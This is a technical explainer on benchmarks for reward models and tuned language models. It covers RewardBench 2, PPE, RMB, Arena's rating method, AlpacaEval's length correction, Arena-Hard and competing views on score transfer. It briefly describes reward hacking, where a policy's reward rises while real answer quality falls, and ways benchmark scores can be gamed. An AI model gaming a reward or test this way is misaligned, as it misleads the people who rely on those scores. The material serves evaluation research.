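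A high hard score can also come from the opposite bias, a preference for plain answers. SOLAR-10.7B, a chat model, apparently has this preference, since it had the best hard score among the top 20, at 69.4, but scored only 57.5 on easy pairs. The gap between easy and hard accuracy is therefore a better measure of style bias than hard accuracy alone.

### Planted errors and natural ones

Inserting errors into a right answer is an easy way to get a wrong one that closely resembles it. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) object that this biases what the errors look like, and that the errors are quite different when reward models guide training. Malik and colleagues later found some support for this while building the factuality part of RewardBench 2. Reward models did worst when every wrong answer had been written without an instruction to make mistakes.

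The correctness half of Frick and colleagues' own test, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), uses only natural errors. They took prompts from five tests with automatic checks: MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), MATH, GPQA (science), MBPP-Plus (code) and IFEval (following exact instructions). Four language models each answered a sample of prompts 32 times. Frick and colleagues dropped prompts that a model always got right or always got wrong, and most of those where fewer than 10% or more than 90% of its answers were correct.

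They score reward models on this half in several ways. One is to draw K of the 32 answers, let the reward model pick one, and plot how often the chosen answer is correct as K grows. A larger draw is more likely to contain a correct answer, but also a wrong one that the reward model overrates. On MBPP-Plus, many reward models started to choose worse answers as K increased.

A simpler measure is accuracy on pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. In 2024, Athene-RM-70B had the best mean across the five tests, at 0.69. No model or LLM judge exceeded 0.63 on GPQA.

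Checking answers with a program makes the labels accurate, and Frick and colleagues describe this correctness signal as unbiased by style, but their results suggest that length can still predict the labels on one test, MBPP-Plus. Their NaiveVerbosityModel baseline, which evidently gives longer answers higher scores, scored about 0.5 on the other four tests and 0.31 on MBPP-Plus. Always choosing the shorter answer would therefore have scored about 0.69 on MBPP-Plus, higher than every entry except one at 0.74.

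JudgeBench uses the same kind of natural errors on harder questions. Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o answer college-level exam questions, logic puzzles, competition maths and programming problems several times each, and kept the questions it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. An automatic checker can reject a correct answer because of its formatting, so they also had GPT-4o mini check the answers and removed any on which it disagreed with the checker.

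LLM judges see each pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped, and contradictory verdicts count as wrong. A judge that flips a coin each time would score 25%, and one that always chose the first answer would score zero. A reward model scores each answer separately, so order doesn't matter and guessing gets 50%. A score of 50% is therefore twice what a judge would get by flipping a coin but no better than chance for a reward model, although Tan and colleagues compare both with a 50% baseline.

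The five reward models tested scored between 59% and 64%. With 350 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about five points either way, so the test can barely rank them. GPT-4o scored 57% as a judge, and o3-mini, an early reasoning model, scored 81% at its highest effort setting.

The model that writes the answers also affects scores. As a judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64% on the GPT-4o pairs but only 45% on a second set built from its own right and wrong answers. Malik and colleagues found that reward models, by contrast, can rank answers from the language model they were built on slightly higher than other reward models do. A test with answers from a single model could therefore favour or penalise some of the models being tested, which is a good reason to use answers from many models.

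### Using preference as the standard

Correctness tests leave out qualities such as clarity, so the other half of PPE uses votes from Chatbot Arena. The 16,038 pairs come from 6,120 people writing in more than 121 languages. Frick and colleagues chose 20 popular models, most of which had already been through preference training, because they expected the answers to be harder to tell apart.

One measure is accuracy on individual votes, excluding ties. Another uses the reward model's choices to rank the 20 language models and compares that ranking with the one from human votes. A reward model can do well on the ranking and still get many individual votes wrong, as long as its mistakes don't consistently favour particular models. The ranking is of little use for best-of-N sampling, where all the answers come from one language model.

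*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) sorts prompts into 49 scenarios, 37 for helpfulness and 12 for harmlessness, on the theory that what people want from an answer depends on the situation. A short answer may suit a request for a summary but not a request for a story. A request about violent crime calls for a firm refusal, while one about self-harm also calls for care, so some of the harmlessness pairs contain two safe answers of unequal quality.

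GPT-4 Turbo supplied the labels. For each prompt, it listed five features a good answer should have, then scored each answer on a five-point scale by how well it showed them. Zhou and colleagues paired answers with different scores, leaving out pairs whose scores differed by 2.5 or more as too easy. In a sample of 200 pairs, the labels agreed with human annotators 75% of the time on helpfulness and 78% on harmlessness.

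Scores on RMB therefore measure agreement with GPT-4 Turbo's judgments, an imperfect proxy for human preference. GPT-4o came first overall, perhaps partly because it shares a developer with the judge. But that can't be the whole explanation, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored best on helpfulness.

### What happens to accuracy on longer lists

RMB also has lists with one winning answer and at least two losing ones. The reward model gets credit for a list only if it ranks the winner above every loser. RewardBench 2 applies the same rule to most of its prompts, with three wrong answers each.

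Suppose a reward model ranks the right answer above any one wrong answer with probability $p$. If its errors were independent, it would choose the right answer out of four with probability $p^3$:

$$0.9^3 \approx 0.73, \qquad 0.8^3 \approx 0.51$$

A ten-point difference on pairs becomes a difference of about 22 points, so lists separate good reward models more clearly.

The errors are not independent, because all three comparisons use the same score for the right answer. If that score is too low, the right answer may lose to several wrong ones at once. With random scores, pairwise accuracy is 50% and the formula gives 12.5%, but the right answer actually comes first 25% of the time. More generally, if average pairwise accuracy is 90%, the right answer can come first on anywhere from 70% of prompts, if no two errors fall on the same prompt, to 90%, if the errors always fall together. For a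 pairwise accuracy of 80%, the range is 40% to 80%.

RMB's results allow a rough check of whether a model's errors on different pairs are independent. If they were, its accuracy on lists with two losing answers would be the square of its accuracy on pairs. The check is rough because RMB's lists vary in length and its pairs were not made simply by splitting up the lists. On helpfulness, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 83.8% on pairs and 70.5% on lists, close to the predicted 70.2%. On harmlessness, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 66.1% on pairs and 29.9% on lists, well below the predicted 43.7%.

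Leading models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench. The change of format alone could lower a score from 90% to 73%. The lower scores leave more room for improvement but are weak evidence that the individual comparisons are harder.

### How RewardBench 2 builds its six domains

RM-Bench and the correctness half of PPE take prompts from tests that developers also use to evaluate tuned language models. If a reward model has trained on those prompts, its test score and the language model's downstream score can rise together without any general improvement. Malik and colleagues therefore used mostly unreleased prompts from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations that users agreed to share. They also checked for overlap with 20 common evaluations.

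| Domain | Prompts | How the right and wrong answers differ |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Three answers contain factual errors, some natural and some induced |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Three answers break an added rule, such as "Answer without the letter u" |
| Maths | 183 | Three answers reach the wrong result |
| Safety | 450 | Three answers wrongly comply or otherwise break the rules for that kind of request |
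| Focus | 495 | Three answers respond to an altered version of the prompt |
| Ties | 102 | Several right answers and several wrong ones |

The labels' reliability depends on the domain. The team checked every maths and safety item by hand, but the factuality labels come from GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The team discarded about 30% of the items because the two models disagreed on them. The remaining labels could still be wrong where both models made the same mistake.

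For precise instruction following, a program checks whether each answer obeys the rule, and all four answers come from the same language model. If they came from different models, a poor answer that obeyed the rule might be compared with an excellent one that broke it, and it isn't obvious which a reward model should prefer. In the safety domain, the team left out several kinds of request on which developers disagree about the right behaviour.

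Ties covers questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The score has two parts. The first requires every right answer to outscore every wrong one. The second compares the gap between right and wrong answers with the spread among the right ones, and the gap should be larger. Here are invented scores from three reward models:

| Reward model | Red | Green | Violet | Brown (wrong) | Spread among right answers | Lowest right minus wrong |
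|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| B | 5.0 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| C | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 0.5 | -0.1 |

Model A passes both parts. Model B ranks all the right answers first but fails the second part, because the gap between its scores for red and violet is larger than the gap between violet and brown. Model C fails because it scores brown above violet. An ordinary accuracy test would treat A and B as equal, yet reinforcement learning with B would push a language model hard towards always answering "red". Adding a constant to all of a model's scores, or doubling them, does not change the result.

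The Ties score is a weighted combination of the two parts. The final RewardBench 2 score is an unweighted average of the six domains, so an instruction-following prompt counts about three times as much as a Focus prompt.

### Scores on RewardBench 2

These are five of the entries in the results that Malik and colleagues published:

| Domain | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B (LLM judge) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (LLM judge) | Claude Opus 4 (LLM judge) | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B |
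|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 84.6 | 87.2 | 75.5 | 82.7 | 69.9 |
| Precise instructions | 66.3 | 54.4 | 61.9 | 41.9 | 42.5 |
| Maths | 77.6 | 72.7 | 89.8 | 74.9 | 62.8 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 91.3 | 88.1 | 89.5 | 93.3 |
| Focus | 98.4 | 96.8 | 80.5 | 86.2 | 96.2 |
| Ties | 81.2 | 90.1 | 81.1 | 83.7 | 74.1 |
| **Average** | 84.1 | 82.1 | 79.5 | 76.5 | 73.1 |

Skywork-Reward-V2 had the best average, scoring 96.7 on safety but only 66.3 on precise instructions. It beat the earlier Skywork model of the same size by 24 points on precise instructions, but by only two or three on safety and Focus, where the older model was already strong. The average also doesn't show what each model is good at. Gemini 2.5 Pro came fifth overall but had the best maths score in the published table, 12 points above Skywork-Reward-V2.

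Malik and colleagues gave the general-purpose LLM judges an advantage by trying two judging prompts and reporting whichever worked better. One asked for the best of four answers, and the other asked for a separate mark from 1 to 10 for each answer. Ties allows only separate marks because a prompt can have more than 20 answers, according to a copy of the project's documentation on Ecosyste.ms. Judges often give several answers the same mark, which makes them poor at fine distinctions. The safety filters of commercial services may also have put the judges at a disadvantage by blocking some of the safety prompts.

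The general-purpose models in these results date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so 84.1 may not be the record for late 2026. The tests are still in use. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 30 September 2026) evaluates a new design on RewardBench 2, PPE, RMB, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. Two of its baselines, InternLM2-7B and Starling-34B, have nearly equal averages across the tests (61.6 and 61.9) but score 53.4 and 45.5 on RewardBench 2.

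Even a score on a named test can be ambiguous. The same comparison gives InternLM2-7B 67.1 under the heading "RMB Pairwise", but Zhou and colleagues had reported 67.1 as the model's overall score, which includes the lists. They reported 78.2 and 71.2 for the two sets of pairs.

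## The datasets that test the tuned language model

A high reward-model score does not guarantee a good language model, so developers also test the tuned model's answers. These tests differ mainly in whether human votes, an LLM judge, or a program decides the score.

| Test | Prompts | What decides the score | Form of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, now Arena | Whatever visitors type | Visitors' votes | Rating from head-to-head comparisons |
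| MT-Bench | 80 two-turn conversations | GPT-4 | Mean mark from 1 to 10 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 instructions | GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo |
| Arena-Hard | 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena | GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate against an early GPT-4 |
| WildBench | 1,024 requests from WildChat | GPT-4 Turbo with a checklist | Marks, or comparisons with three baselines |
| IFEval | 541 prompts with checkable instructions | A program | Share followed |
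| IFBench | Prompts with 58 newer kinds of checkable instruction | A program | Share followed |
| LiveBench | 1,000 questions, replaced in stages | Answer keys and code tests | Average over six categories |

### How Arena turns votes into ratings

Chatbot Arena began as a research project at UC Berkeley and later became LMArena. Arena took its current name in January 2026, when it reported more than 5 million monthly users. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes most of the current procedure:

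1. Filter the votes. Arena removes conversations in which a user tried to find out which model was answering, and users with statistically odd voting patterns. It also limits how many votes it keeps for very common prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes.
2. Fit the Bradley-Terry model. Each language model gets one strength, and a logistic regression finds the strengths that best predict the votes. Since July 2025, Arena has given less weight to battles that appear often, because older models would otherwise have more influence than new ones.
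3. Calculate a 95% confidence interval for each rating.
4. Turn the intervals into ranks. In a copy of the older leaderboard's code on Hugging Face, a model's rank is one plus the number of models whose entire interval lies above its own.

Suppose model A's interval is 1495 to 1505, B's is 1487 to 1499 and C's is 1480 to 1488. A and B share first place because their intervals overlap. C comes second because only A's interval lies entirely above C's.

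Style control adds variables to the same regression. The first version, in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), had four: answer length and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. LMSYS is the research group that then ran the site. With one style variable, the equation is

$$P(\text{left wins}) = \sigma\big(\beta_{\text{left}} - \beta_{\text{right}} + \gamma z\big)$$

where the $\beta$s are the models' strengths, $z$ is the difference in style and $\gamma$ is its effect on votes. The regression estimates all of these together, then Arena ranks the models by $\beta$ alone.

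For length, $z$ is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum, then normalised. Before normalising, a gap of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) gives 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40.

LMSYS estimated a coefficient of 0.249 for length and at most 0.031 for each formatting feature. If two models were equally strong and $z$ were 1, the longer answer would therefore win about 56% of the time. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, so much of the apparent preference for lists was probably a preference for length.

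With all four controls, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th in the 2024 ranking and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. LMSYS acknowledges that the data are observational. Working through a problem step by step can make an answer both longer and better, so style control may also remove credit the answer deserves.

Arena publishes its text ranking with and without style control. It had been turning 10% of ordinary single-model chats into battles between two randomly chosen models, and in May 2026 it began counting votes from these battles too. Voters in them favoured the answer on the left and models from the same developer as the earlier replies, so Arena added a variable for each bias. These chats also contain longer and harder prompts and more coding, so a model's rating can shift with the mix of prompts even if the model stays the same.

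### How AlpacaEval 2 corrects for length

Collecting enough human votes is too slow and expensive for a developer comparing many versions of a model. MT-Bench was an early substitute in which GPT-4 scores each answer. AlpacaEval 2 instead has GPT-4 Turbo compare the model's answer with a baseline answer, also written by GPT-4 Turbo. For each of 805 instructions, the judge gives a probability that the model's answer is better, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities.

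Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that this score was easy to manipulate. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% when they told it to be concise and 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible.

Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. It starts with a regression that predicts the judge's preference from three terms:

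$$q = \sigma\left(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_m \tanh\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\right)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\right)$$

Here $m$ is the tested model, $b$ is the baseline, $\ell$ is answer length, $s$ is the standard deviation of the length differences, and $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of instruction $x$ for the baseline. The tanh function limits the effect of very large length differences.

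The calculation has three steps:

1. Estimate the difficulty of every instruction from all the models together.
2. Keep those difficulties fixed and estimate the other terms separately for each model, so that adding a model to the leaderboard does not change earlier scores.
3. Set the length term to zero, calculate the probability for each instruction and average the results.

Suppose that on one instruction the model term is -0.4, the length term is 0.6 and the instruction term is 0.1. They add up to 0.3, which gives a 57% chance of winning. Without the length term, the total is -0.3 and the chance falls to 43%.

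This creates a new way to cheat, because a developer could cut answers short whenever the model was doing badly. The regression would then attribute those losses to length and remove them from the score. Dubois and colleagues add a weak penalty on the length coefficient to make this harder.

The correction narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's range across the concise and detailed prompts to between 41.9% and 51.6%. It worked less well for some other models, such as Claude 2.1, whose range went from 9.2%–24.4% to 18.2%–30.3%. Some of the remaining variation may reflect a real difference in quality, since a model told to be concise can also leave out useful information.

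### How Arena-Hard selects and judges prompts

Easy prompts are a poor way to compare strong models, because all the answers may be good. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, therefore built Arena-Hard from the more demanding prompts that people had typed into Chatbot Arena:

1. They started with 200,000 prompts and removed duplicates, conversations with several turns and prompts in languages other than English.
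2. They grouped similar prompts into about 4,000 topics.
3. GPT-4 Turbo checked each prompt for seven qualities: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application. Each quality was worth one point.
4. They discarded prompts with fewer than six points and topics with an average below five.
5. They chose 250 of the remaining topics at random and took two prompts from each.

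To score a model, GPT-4 Turbo compares the model's answer to each prompt with one from GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4. The judge first writes its own solution, then gives a verdict on a five-point scale from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. It repeats each comparison with the answers in reverse order, for a total of 1,000 judgments per model. A Bradley-Terry fit converts these judgments into a win rate against GPT-4-0314, with heavy losses counting more than narrow ones.

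The prompts lean towards technical work. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo, as a judge, ranked OpenAI's models slightly higher, and Anthropic's lower, than human voters did. Combining its judgments with those of Gemini 1.5 Pro reduced this bias.

Arena-Hard also has a style-controlled version. Asking Llama 3.1 70B for more detail raised its uncorrected score from 44.5 to 53.5 but lowered its style-controlled score from 41.7 to 39.8. Asking for more Markdown formatting lowered the style-controlled score to 34.9. Li and colleagues conclude that developers cannot game the controlled score through length or formatting. Their results support this in that neither request raised the score, but the 6.8-point drop with more Markdown shows that formatting can still affect it considerably.

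WildBench also takes its prompts from real conversations, but it gives the judge a separate checklist for each task. It uses a simpler rule for length, which turns a narrow win in a pairwise comparison into a tie if the winning answer is much longer.

### Separability and confidence agreement

A test can rank models correctly on average and still be too imprecise to tell two similar models apart. Li and colleagues therefore use two measures based on 95% confidence intervals, which they estimate by resampling the judgments.

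Separability is the share of model pairs whose confidence intervals do not overlap. Confidence agreement compares one test with another, usually Chatbot Arena. A pair scores 1 if both tests separate the models and put them in the same order, -1 if both separate them but in opposite orders, and 0 if either test does not separate them. Confidence agreement is the average of these scores over all pairs.

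Here are invented intervals for four models:

| Model | Human votes | Test X | Test Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60–64 | 70–78 | 50–70 |
| B | 54–58 | 66–74 | 45–65 |
| C | 48–52 | 50–58 | 40–60 |
| D | 40–44 | 60–64 | 30–48 |

The human votes separate all six pairs. Test X separates every pair except A and B, so its separability is 5/6, or 83%. It puts C and D in the wrong order, so its confidence agreement is (4 - 1)/6 = 0.5. Test Y puts all four in the right order but separates only A and D, so its separability and confidence agreement are both 1/6, or 17%. Test Y would look better by Spearman's rho, at 1.0 against 0.8.

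MT-Bench had the same problem as Test Y when Li and colleagues compared three tests on 20 leading models from April 2024. Its rank correlation with Chatbot Arena was 0.90, but it could separate fewer than a quarter of the pairs:

| | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | 87.4% | 83.2% | 22.6% |
| Confidence agreement with Chatbot Arena | 90.9% | 82.5% | 26.6% |

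These figures do not quite fit the published definition. A pair that a test cannot separate scores 0, so an average over all pairs could not exceed the test's separability, but the published scores for Arena-Hard and MT-Bench do. Li and colleagues may have averaged only over the 85.8% of pairs that Chatbot Arena separates. MT-Bench could then score up to about 26%, which is close to its published figure.

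A benchmark can also have high separability when its judge is consistently wrong. If the judge always favours long answers, resampling its verdicts will produce narrow intervals around biased scores. Separability is therefore useful only alongside a comparison with human votes or another trusted standard.

### Programs and answer keys

IFEval uses 25 kinds of instruction that a program can check, such as "write more than 300 words", so it doesn't need a judge. Strict grading checks the answer as written, while loose grading also accepts an answer that passes after simple changes, such as removing an introductory line. Neither method measures the quality of the writing.

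Developers can also train on the same kinds of instruction that IFEval tests. Ai2's IFBench uses 58 other kinds to check whether a model has learned to follow precise instructions more generally.

*LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) is designed to limit contamination by changing its questions. Its 18 tasks cover mathematics, coding, reasoning, language, instruction following and data analysis. Some use recent competitions, news articles or datasets, and others are harder versions of older tests. In one task, the model must correct the spelling in a recent research abstract without changing anything else.

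White and colleagues replace about a sixth of LiveBench's questions each month, starting with the oldest and easiest tasks. They keep new questions private for a month but already use them to score models on the leaderboard. Because the questions change, a lower score in a later edition does not necessarily mean a worse model.

In the 2024 results, o1-preview had the highest overall average, 64.7, but scored only 50.8 on coding, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 67.1.

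Open post-training projects usually combine such tests with older, fixed ones. Ai2's suite for Tülu 3 included MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects), GSM8K and MATH (school and competition mathematics), and HumanEval (short programming tasks). A program compares the final answer with a key or runs the code. These scores are easy to reproduce, but the questions have been public for years and can end up in training data.

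### Which tests are still useful in 2026

Arena is still adding models to its text leaderboard, including GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon in September 2026. It also has a leaderboard for expert-level prompts, which make up 5.5% of all prompts. The older "hard" category includes about a third of them, which is too many to isolate the questions that best separate leading models.

IFEval is close to saturation. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) reports that nine of 23 models scored between 87% and 92% on IFEval, though they ranked from 10th to 56th on Chatbot Arena. When Ai2 evaluated Olmo 3 in late 2025, it added IFBench and harder mathematics and coding tests but kept IFEval and AlpacaEval 2.

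MT-Bench was already too coarse to distinguish the leading models of 2024. The original Arena-Hard now leaves models less room to improve, since Gemini 2.0 Flash won 83% of its comparisons in the 2025 results. A second version came out that year with new prompts, stronger baselines and newer judges. Win rates should therefore be reported with the test version, because 60% against a newer baseline may be a better result than 80% against GPT-4-0314.

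Arena has also moved beyond votes on single answers. Its *Product Changelog* (2026) lists a factuality ranking and a test of agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. The agent test uses signals from real sessions, such as whether a user had to correct the model. The test's first steerability score rewarded models for fixing a mistake after a correction but not for avoiding the mistake, so Arena changed the score in September.

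In July 2026 Arena launched AutoEvals, which rank new models using reward models trained on its users' preferences. A new model can therefore be ranked on the day of its release, before many people have voted. But a language model tuned against a similar reward model could rank higher there than it would with human voters.

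## Three views on whether scores carry over

AutoEvals are useful only if a reward model trained on past votes can judge answers from models that have no votes yet. Researchers disagree about when to expect that. One view is that answers differ in a general quality, which any good dataset measures. Another is that a reward model's value depends on the policy, prompts and algorithm used in training. A third is that people have diverse preferences, which no single score can represent. Few researchers hold only one of these views, and several papers argue for two.

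### The general-quality view

On this view, most people would agree about which of two answers is better if they had time to check, because the better one is correct, follows the instructions, or at least addresses the question. Every carefully built preference dataset measures roughly this quality, plus some errors of its own. A reward model that does well on one test and badly on the next has learned too many of the errors in its training data and needs better data.

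Liu and colleagues at Skywork blame the weakness of open reward models on preference data that is too narrow, labeled by language models, or checked too little. They argue partly by elimination. Other teams had tried new loss functions and changes to the model's design, but in the one family Liu and colleagues compared, no variant had a better average than the original. They therefore kept the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss and focused on the data.

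Their best argument is that the resulting 8B model outscored every other open reward model on each of seven tests. The tests use quite different standards, including human votes, GPT-4 ratings, program-checked answers and pairs designed to expose a bias towards style, so tuning to one would not obviously help with the rest. A much smaller model trained on the same data also had a higher average score than the best earlier open model, which is about 40 times its size, so they attribute the results more to the data than to the base model.

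If quality is general, a cheap test should also help developers choose a reward model. Frick and colleagues hold that only the final language model matters, but few developers can afford to train and evaluate a new one for every candidate reward model. They built PPE as a substitute and tried to make it resemble training, so its correctness half uses only naturally occurring mistakes. They assume that an expert would always prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one. For the human-preference half, they pool votes from thousands of people so that no individual's quirks decide the score.

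Frick and colleagues also expect a strong reward model to do well in every domain, because training can exploit a weakness in any one of them. This fits their finding that a reward model's scores in its weakest categories predicted later human votes better than its average score did.

The case for a general test is simplest for best-of-N sampling, where the reward model only has to put the best of a few answers first, and a test can measure that directly. Consistent with this, Malik and colleagues found a strong correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and best-of-N results. The factuality score correlated best with those results because, they say, spotting false statements helps with many kinds of task. They also found that, for every base model they tried, training on two preference mixtures together gave a better average than training on either alone. Both results are what one would expect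 if different datasets measured overlapping parts of the same thing.

None of this requires every test to be good. Frick and colleagues distrust high scores on the original RewardBench. So do Liu and colleagues, who also advise against judging a reward model by any single test. Both groups conclude that the field needs harder tests and better data, but someone who doubts that any fixed test can work could cite the same results. Frick and colleagues also leave room for that doubt, because they limit their claim about downstream performance to the one base model and one algorithm (DPO) they tried.

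### The training-setup view

Another view is that it makes little sense to ask which reward model is best until the developer has said how the model will be used. A reward model that works well with one policy can fail with another, so no fixed test can rank reward models for all uses.

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) distinguish reward-model error from policy regret, which leaderboards tend to merge. Reward-model error is the difference between the reward model's judgements and the true standard. Policy regret is how much worse the language model turns out than if it had been trained on the true standard. Tests measure reward-model error, even though developers care about policy regret. In synthetic experiments, Wen and colleagues found only a loose relationship between the two, and reward models with similar accuracy produced policies of quite different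 quality.

They explain this with the regressional Goodhart effect, in which choosing whatever scores highest on an imperfect measure also selects for the measure's errors. Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but optimisation concentrates on the answers with the highest scores. A reward model may therefore do no harm by confusing two poor answers, but could ruin the policy by giving its top score to a bad one.

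The algorithm also affects which mistakes matter. Wen and colleagues found that the most informative comparisons for best-of-N were between middling and poor answers. For PPO, which moves the policy further, they were between the best and middling answers. A test with a fixed set of pairs therefore suits some algorithms better than others.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, make the strongest argument for this view, because it applies even to a reward model with perfect accuracy. It rests on reward variance, which measures how far apart the reward model places the answers that a given policy tends to write:

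$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,\,y' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $y$ and $y'$ are two answers drawn independently from the policy $\pi$. Take three answers to one prompt, where A is better than B and B is better than C, and two invented reward models. Policy P writes B and C equally often and almost never writes A. Policy Q writes A and B equally often and almost never writes C. Ignoring the rare answer in each case gives these variances:

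| Reward model | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C | Variance for policy P | Variance for policy Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | -1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Y | 1 | -0.98 | -1 | 0.0001 | 0.98 |

Both reward models rank every pair correctly, so each would score 100% on an accuracy test, and best-of-N sampling would give identical results with either. They behave very differently in reinforcement learning, because PPO and similar methods make an answer more likely when it scores above the policy's average and less likely when it scores below. Reward model Y gives nearly everything policy P writes about the same score, so P has almost nothing to learn from. Policy Q gets a clearer signal from Y than from X. Rescaling Y's scores would not remove the contrast between P and Q, because it multiplies the variance of the scores by the same factor for both policies.

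Razin and colleagues prove that training must be slow when the average variance over the training prompts is low, however accurate the reward model. For a simplified kind of policy, they also prove that two reward models can each give fast training for one group of starting policies and arbitrarily slow training for another. They therefore object to leaderboards that rank reward models without regard to the language model being trained. They still consider accuracy desirable, partly because it reduces reward hacking, in which the policy's reward rises while the real quality of its answers falls. They agree with the general-quality view in one respect, since they prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N.

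In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, a later paper from the same group, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) argue that some reward-model mistakes improve training. Suppose a policy often writes a mediocre answer and rarely writes the best one. A correct, moderate reward makes the mediocre answer even more common, and the policy can get stuck there for a long time. A reward model that wrongly gave the mediocre answer a low score would push the policy away from it sooner. That low score counts as an error in an accuracy test, although it may help this policy and do nothing for another that never writes the mediocre answer. Shang and colleagues propose versions of accuracy that account for how harmful each mistake is likely to be. These usually predict results better than plain accuracy, but sometimes they still predict them poorly.

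Malik and colleagues also belong in this group, because their results with PPO differed so much from those with best-of-N. Some reward models with high test scores produced poor policies when they came from a different model family than the policy, or had been trained on different prompts than the ones used in PPO. They advise copying the training recipe behind a top reward model instead of downloading the model itself. They call accuracy necessary but not sufficient for good reinforcement learning.

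On this view, tests are still useful if they resemble the intended use, but its supporters don't fully agree on what that means. Razin and colleagues warn that accuracy on other models' answers can be misleading. Wen and colleagues, however, found no consistent benefit from testing on answers written by the policy's own starting model, and gained more from using more answers per prompt.

### The diverse-preferences view

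Both views above assume a single true standard for the reward model to match. There may be several if people want different things from the same prompt. Disagreement between labellers is then information about what each of them wants, and averaging their labels loses some of that information.

Suppose that 70% of voters prefer short answers and 30% prefer detailed ones, and that everyone votes for their own preference 90% of the time. The short answer wins

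$$0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.66$$

of the votes. A Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to these votes learns a score gap of $\ln(0.66/0.34) \approx 0.66$ in favour of the short answer. The gap that describes a member of the majority is 2.2, and for a member of the minority it is -2.2. The learned reward amounts to a mild preference for brevity, which none of these people has.

The reward model is right on 66% of new votes from the same population, but on only 34% of votes from a population with the proportions reversed, which is worse than guessing. More careful voting would widen the gap. If everyone always voted for their own preference, the figures would be 70% and 30%. Cleaning the labels would not help, because they accurately recorded what those voters wanted. This is the strongest reason not to expect a learned reward to carry over from one population to another.

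Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, complain that existing tests assume a "universal preference". In one example, a terse, formal definition of armed robbery suits a request for precise legal wording, while a longer, casual explanation suits someone preparing a safety workshop for teenagers. Their test includes both requests, so an answer that should win under one should lose under the other. They also reword each request because, they argue, a reward model that understands a preference should recognise it in other words. They found that even the best reward models often failed to adapt.

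In *RMGAP*, though, the prompt states what the user wants. A reward model scores an answer together with its prompt, so it could in principle get every case right with a single score. The test therefore supports a modest version of the view, that reward models apply one standard too rigidly and could learn to do better.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) addresses the harder case, in which the prompt does not state the preference. Each question comes from a particular user and has a list of points that this user wants covered. A language model writes the chosen answer using the list and the rejected answer under instructions to avoid those points. Human raters gave both answers high marks for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, but only the chosen ones did well on the user's points. In the main comparison, the reward models receive the question and the answers without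 the user's history, because standard reward models are not trained to use it. Each model therefore ranks two answers the same way for every user who asks the question, and when users disagree, its ranking is wrong for some of them.

Ma and colleagues also rely on the general-quality view in two places. The reward models mostly did better than chance without any information about the user, which Ma and colleagues attribute to overlap between what individuals want and what people want in general. They also claim that scores on their fixed test predict results under both best-of-N and PPO, and predict them better than earlier tests of personal preference do. Frick and colleagues make the same kind of claim for PPE, but with a different standard for a good answer.

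The views differ most sharply on pooling people's preferences. Frick and colleagues combine the preferences of thousands of voters so that a reward model can't score well by matching one person's taste. Proponents of the diverse-preferences view object that pooling makes minority tastes disappear from the data. Liu and colleagues recognise that human preferences sometimes conflict and recorded how controversial each choice was, but they still trained on one label per pair.

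### What each view predicts

The views are compatible in many cases. An answer can contain an error that everyone would object to and be written in a style that only some readers like. A reward model can score that answer correctly and still work poorly for training a particular policy. To separate the views, an experiment has to change one thing and keep the rest fixed. If quality is general, cleaner labels should help almost everywhere. If the training setup matters most, changing the policy should change which reward model is best, and if preferences are diverse, changing the voters should change it too.

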